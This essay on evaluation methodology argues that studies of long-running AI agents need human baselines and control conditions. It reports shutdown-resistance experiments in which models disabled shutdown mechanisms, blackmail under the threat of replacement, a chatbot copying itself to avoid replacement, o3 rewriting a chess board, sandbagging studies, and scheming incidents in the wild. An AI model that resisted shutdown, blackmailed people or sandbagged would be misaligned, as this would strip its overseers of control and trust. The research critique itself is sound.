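A dispute about shutdown shows how much can depend on untested ideas about people. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and the wording of the instructions affected how often they did so. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) had examined an earlier version of the experiment, in which a shutdown warning interrupted a series of maths problems. The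 three models they tested stopped resisting when the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

In the discussion that followed, one reader compared the model to someone taking a maths quiz who has agreed to give up their pen if anyone comes to take it, and for whom hiding the pen would be strange. A defender of the analysis compared the situation instead to an escape room, where a voice warns that taking the key will end the game and players naturally suspect a puzzle. Both comparisons are guesses about human behaviour, and they lead to opposite conclusions. Giving thirty people the same maths problems and the same warning would show which guess is closer.

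Even a clear human result can mislead when a trial concerns distress, because the agent may be copying despair from human writing. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, tested a similar explanation for an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers, asked to predict how a person would score, got the direction and size of both changes right. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was plausibly continuing familiar text.

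A match between an agent's despairing messages and those of isolated people would be ambiguous for the same reason. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing the machine with an identical copy that has not gone through the suspected cause. Most of the 43 studies they audited made this comparison, but none of those on models trained on text included a test that ruled out the training text as the explanation.

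Long trials have an advantage here because an unanswered email can upset an agent's plans without describing distress, which gives the model less to imitate. An evaluator could show other models the log up to that point and ask them to predict the agent's next messages. If the agent expressed despair that the other models failed to predict, and did so again in repeated runs, it would be worth examining what was happening inside the agent's model.

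The claim that agents are unfit for a job depends on the working-arrangement baseline instead.

### Twelve failures in thirty runs

In this invented example, an agent runs a simulated shop alone for a year, 30 times. In 12 of the runs it leaves the shelves empty for three days while goods sit in storage. The published headline is "AI agents lose the thread on long jobs". Thirty people then do the same job under matched conditions, with one of two results:

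| | Agent runs that failed | People who failed | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 30 points | 8 to 49 points |
| Second case | 12 of 30 (40%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 7 points | −17 to 29 points |

The intervals use Newcombe's method, which suits small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against the usual textbook formula in tests this small. That formula gives 9 to 51 points for the first case, so the choice of method makes little difference here, but it can matter more when one group has almost no failures.

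In the first case, a fair headline would be "Working alone, AI agents left a simulated shop's shelves empty more often than people did". The claim about agents still holds, but only for one model in one harness, and the size of the gap is very uncertain. "Four times as often" would be accurate for these 60 runs, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 13. The headline could keep the words "on long jobs" only if the gap widened as the year went on.

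In the second case, the subject of the conclusion should be the task, because the trial no longer gives a good reason to single out agents: "Running a simulated shop alone defeats many people and AI agents". Writing that agents do as well as people would be just as wrong, since the interval still includes a failure rate 29 points higher for agents. Showing that the two rates are within ten points of each other would take 400 to 500 runs each by people and agents.

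Suppose that, in the second case, another 30 people do the job with regular breaks and colleagues to consult, and only two fail. This support has cut the human failure rate by 27 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 45). The conditions therefore explain most of the human failures, and the headline becomes "People run a simulated shop well with breaks and colleagues, but often fail alone".

Nobody has yet given the agents any support, so it is too early to say the same of them. If agents with scheduled resets and someone to ask fail in three of 30 runs, the conditions explain much of their trouble too. If they still fail in 12, they have a problem that the conditions don't explain, and it was hidden because the people working alone also did poorly.

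The second result left open whether the agent should replace the staff. The third shows that it shouldn't as it stands, because without support it fails 33 percentage points more often than the supported people (95% confidence interval 12 to 52). An accurate report would state both that the agent did about as badly as people in the same conditions and that it did much worse than the staff it might replace.

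Human and agent results need to be compared using the same summary statistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarising people's results differently from the model's. Otherwise, a report could compare the average agent with the best person, or the best agent with the average person, without explaining why.

### What ape research got wrong

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming has drawn strong conclusions without adequate comparisons. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The paper compares scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

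A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which seemed to be a newly invented phrase. But researchers tended to write down the most impressive combinations without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange.

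Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in the scheming literature: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and language that assumes the models have intentions. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

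The lack of controls is the most relevant fault for long trials. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did so. One would expect the same result from models that simply follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

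They also suggest an easy control for alarming scenarios, which is to keep the conflict but remove the threat. A model that has orders both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between them. If it also wavers when told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, its wavering over shutdown is not evidence of a wish to survive.

This kind of control changes the agent's situation to find out what triggers the behaviour, while a human baseline keeps the situation and changes the worker. Most long trials have neither. Summerfield and colleagues write that people under the same conditions are a more realistic standard of comparison than perfect behaviour, because any system makes some mistakes. A single strange broadcast from a radio agent has the same weakness as the "water bird" example until someone also counts the ordinary broadcasts.

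Summerfield and colleagues illustrate each fault with selected examples, so they don't establish how common the faults are. They acknowledge that some studies have good controls, and they don't claim that scheming is unlikely.

Anecdotes still shape public debate. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes a lecture in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton talked about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced. Hinton concluded that the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down". The story alone doesn't show how often this happened or whether the chatbot's instructions had encouraged the copying.

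### How researchers have replied

Defenders of the criticised experiments have accepted much of the case for controls, but argue that controls are less necessary for some purposes. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario closed off other options and put the model under strong pressure. Defenders reply that this was a stress test, and that one genuine case of blackmail is enough, without a control group, to disprove the claim that a model never blackmails anyone.

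Even in a long trial, a single run in which an agent reports its own fees to the FBI proves that this can happen, but it can't show that agents tend to do it or that people wouldn't.

Defenders of words like "deceive" are less willing to give them up. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour on stage reveals little about the person. Defenders reply that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, so its apparent aims matter whatever lies behind them. That is a good reason to use such words when the behaviour is stable. But in a long run the character may change, as Claudius did for a day when it claimed to wear a blazer, and a label based on one episode may be wrong for the rest of the run.

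Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) extend the critique in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* by distinguishing evidence of what a model does, what harm follows, and why the model does it. Readers often take a word like "deception" as a claim about causes when the data describe only behaviour. The paper also cites a review that found no human baseline in eight of nine safety benchmarks.

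Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave more generally. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Researchers who found a 6% rate after harmful training would therefore need this comparison before attributing the misalignment to the harmful content.

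Other researchers have tried to supply better data. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies one factor at a time because earlier tests, with at most a few dozen scenarios, could not reliably separate the factors. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked outside the laboratory. It searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

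These incidents show that scheming also occurs outside contrived experiments. They are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because people post the conversations that alarm them and the total number of conversations is unknown. Part of the increase may also come from more people using agents. There is also no figure for how often human assistants ignore instructions or hide mistakes.

### Objections to comparing agents with people

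One objection to human comparisons is that they may seem to excuse harm. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's commentary on the blackmail experiment, notes that employees have always been tempted to use immoral means. Companies don't tolerate blackmail just because some employees attempt it. The objection applies whenever a report uses "people do it too" to argue against safeguards, but not when the report uses the human result to find a cause. A shared failure can even make the remedy easier to find, since employers already require second signatures and audits for people.

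The shutdown experiments illustrate why cause and harm need separate sentences. Even if most people would also have disabled the mechanism, an agent that removes obstacles to its task could be dangerous.

Copies of one model can also fail together in a way that separate people usually don't. Suppose 100 shops each have a 10% chance of failing in any month. If a different person manages each shop and they fail independently, 20 or more shops will fail together in only about one month in 500. If copies of one model run all the shops, a confusing notice from a shared supplier could stop every copy at once. The average could still be ten failures a month, but with all 100 shops failing in one month out of ten.

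A report that gives only the average failure rate would miss this difference. The objection therefore holds for any decision to use one model in many places. Evaluators can respond by giving many copies the same events and checking whether they fail on the same day. Shared training can produce other kinds of joint behaviour. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* discusses a July 2026 attack in which many OpenAI agents took part, and mentions reports that their model had been tuned to cooperate, which would make the coordination less surprising. People can fail together too, as when they all follow the same bad instruction from head office, but they are more likely than copies of one model to differ in whether they notice the problem.

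Some uses need an absolute limit. If a drug pump may fail no more than once in 1,000 runs, an agent that fails once in 200 is five times over the limit, even if nurses fail once in 100. The objection is therefore right about whether to approve the agent. The human figure is still useful because it shows that nurses exceed the limit too, so both need a further check. Thirty runs would be far too few for approval by this standard. It would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

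The last objection is that models change faster than anyone can study people. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 79% to 96% for five leading models in Anthropic's original test. *From 8B to frontier* later tested 22 models on blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios. Five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in at most 1% of runs in every condition, although DeepSeek V3.2 still did very badly. The five models' rates may be low partly because they have learned to recognise such tests, but a claim about "AI agents" based on the 2025 rates would still be out of date.

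People change much more slowly than models, which is also a reason to collect human data early. If Andon Labs had tested 30 people on the original Vending-Bench in 2025, those results would still serve as a baseline for every model tested on it since. The objection does hold when the task changes along with the models, as it did with Vending-Bench 2.

Speed matters most when a trial reveals something dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early publication is sometimes justified, though they think the field has put too much weight on speed. Gupta and colleagues note that calls for more evidence delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels, and they consider a documented behaviour enough to justify monitoring and incident reports. A developer who finds agents disabling a safety check should therefore publish a warning at once, give the number of runs, and state plainly that no people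 have yet faced the same situation.
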